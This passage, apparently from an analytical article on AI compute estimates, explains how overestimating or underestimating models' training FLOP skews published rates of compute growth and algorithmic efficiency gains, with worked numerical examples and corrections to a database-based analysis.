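and the estimate falls from 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 7.3 × 10²⁵, a factor of four. Any error in the size of the model counts twice, because a larger model is also assumed to train on more text. Nesov infers the size partly from what Anthropic charges and how efficiently its chips probably run, neither of which determines it precisely. He chose the new values to fit Anthropic's statement, so they don't confirm it independently. He also notes that the statement is about "most" models, and thinks the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more than 10²⁶.

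Overestimating a newer model's compute makes progress look slower than it was. Suppose a model took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and two years later another model matches it with an estimated 10²⁵ FLOP. The apparent gain is fourfold, or a factor of 2 per year. If the estimate is three times too high, the newer model took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the gain is 12-fold, or a factor of 3.46 per year. The error therefore understates the annual gain by a factor of √3, or 1.73. The same error would understate it by a factor of 3 if the models were one year apart, but by only 1.25 if they were five years apart.

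Errors in the two estimates can also cancel. If outsiders had overestimated both models' compute threefold, the ratio between them would still be right. If they had overestimated only the older model's compute, progress would look too fast. Kaplan's statement therefore suggests that published rates are too low only if estimates for recent models are too high by a larger factor than those for earlier ones. In the formula for composite scores, if the overestimate grew from zero to threefold over two years, compute would have grown 2.6 times per year instead of 4.5, and the estimated efficiency gain would rise from about 6 to 10 times per year.

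Methods that look for record-setting models are biased in the other direction, toward overestimating progress, because a model can falsely appear to set a record when its compute is underestimated. Early versions of Scher's analysis estimated efficiency gains of about 200 times per year, largely because of a few wrong database entries, including those for Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. After he corrected them, the estimate fell by more than two thirds.
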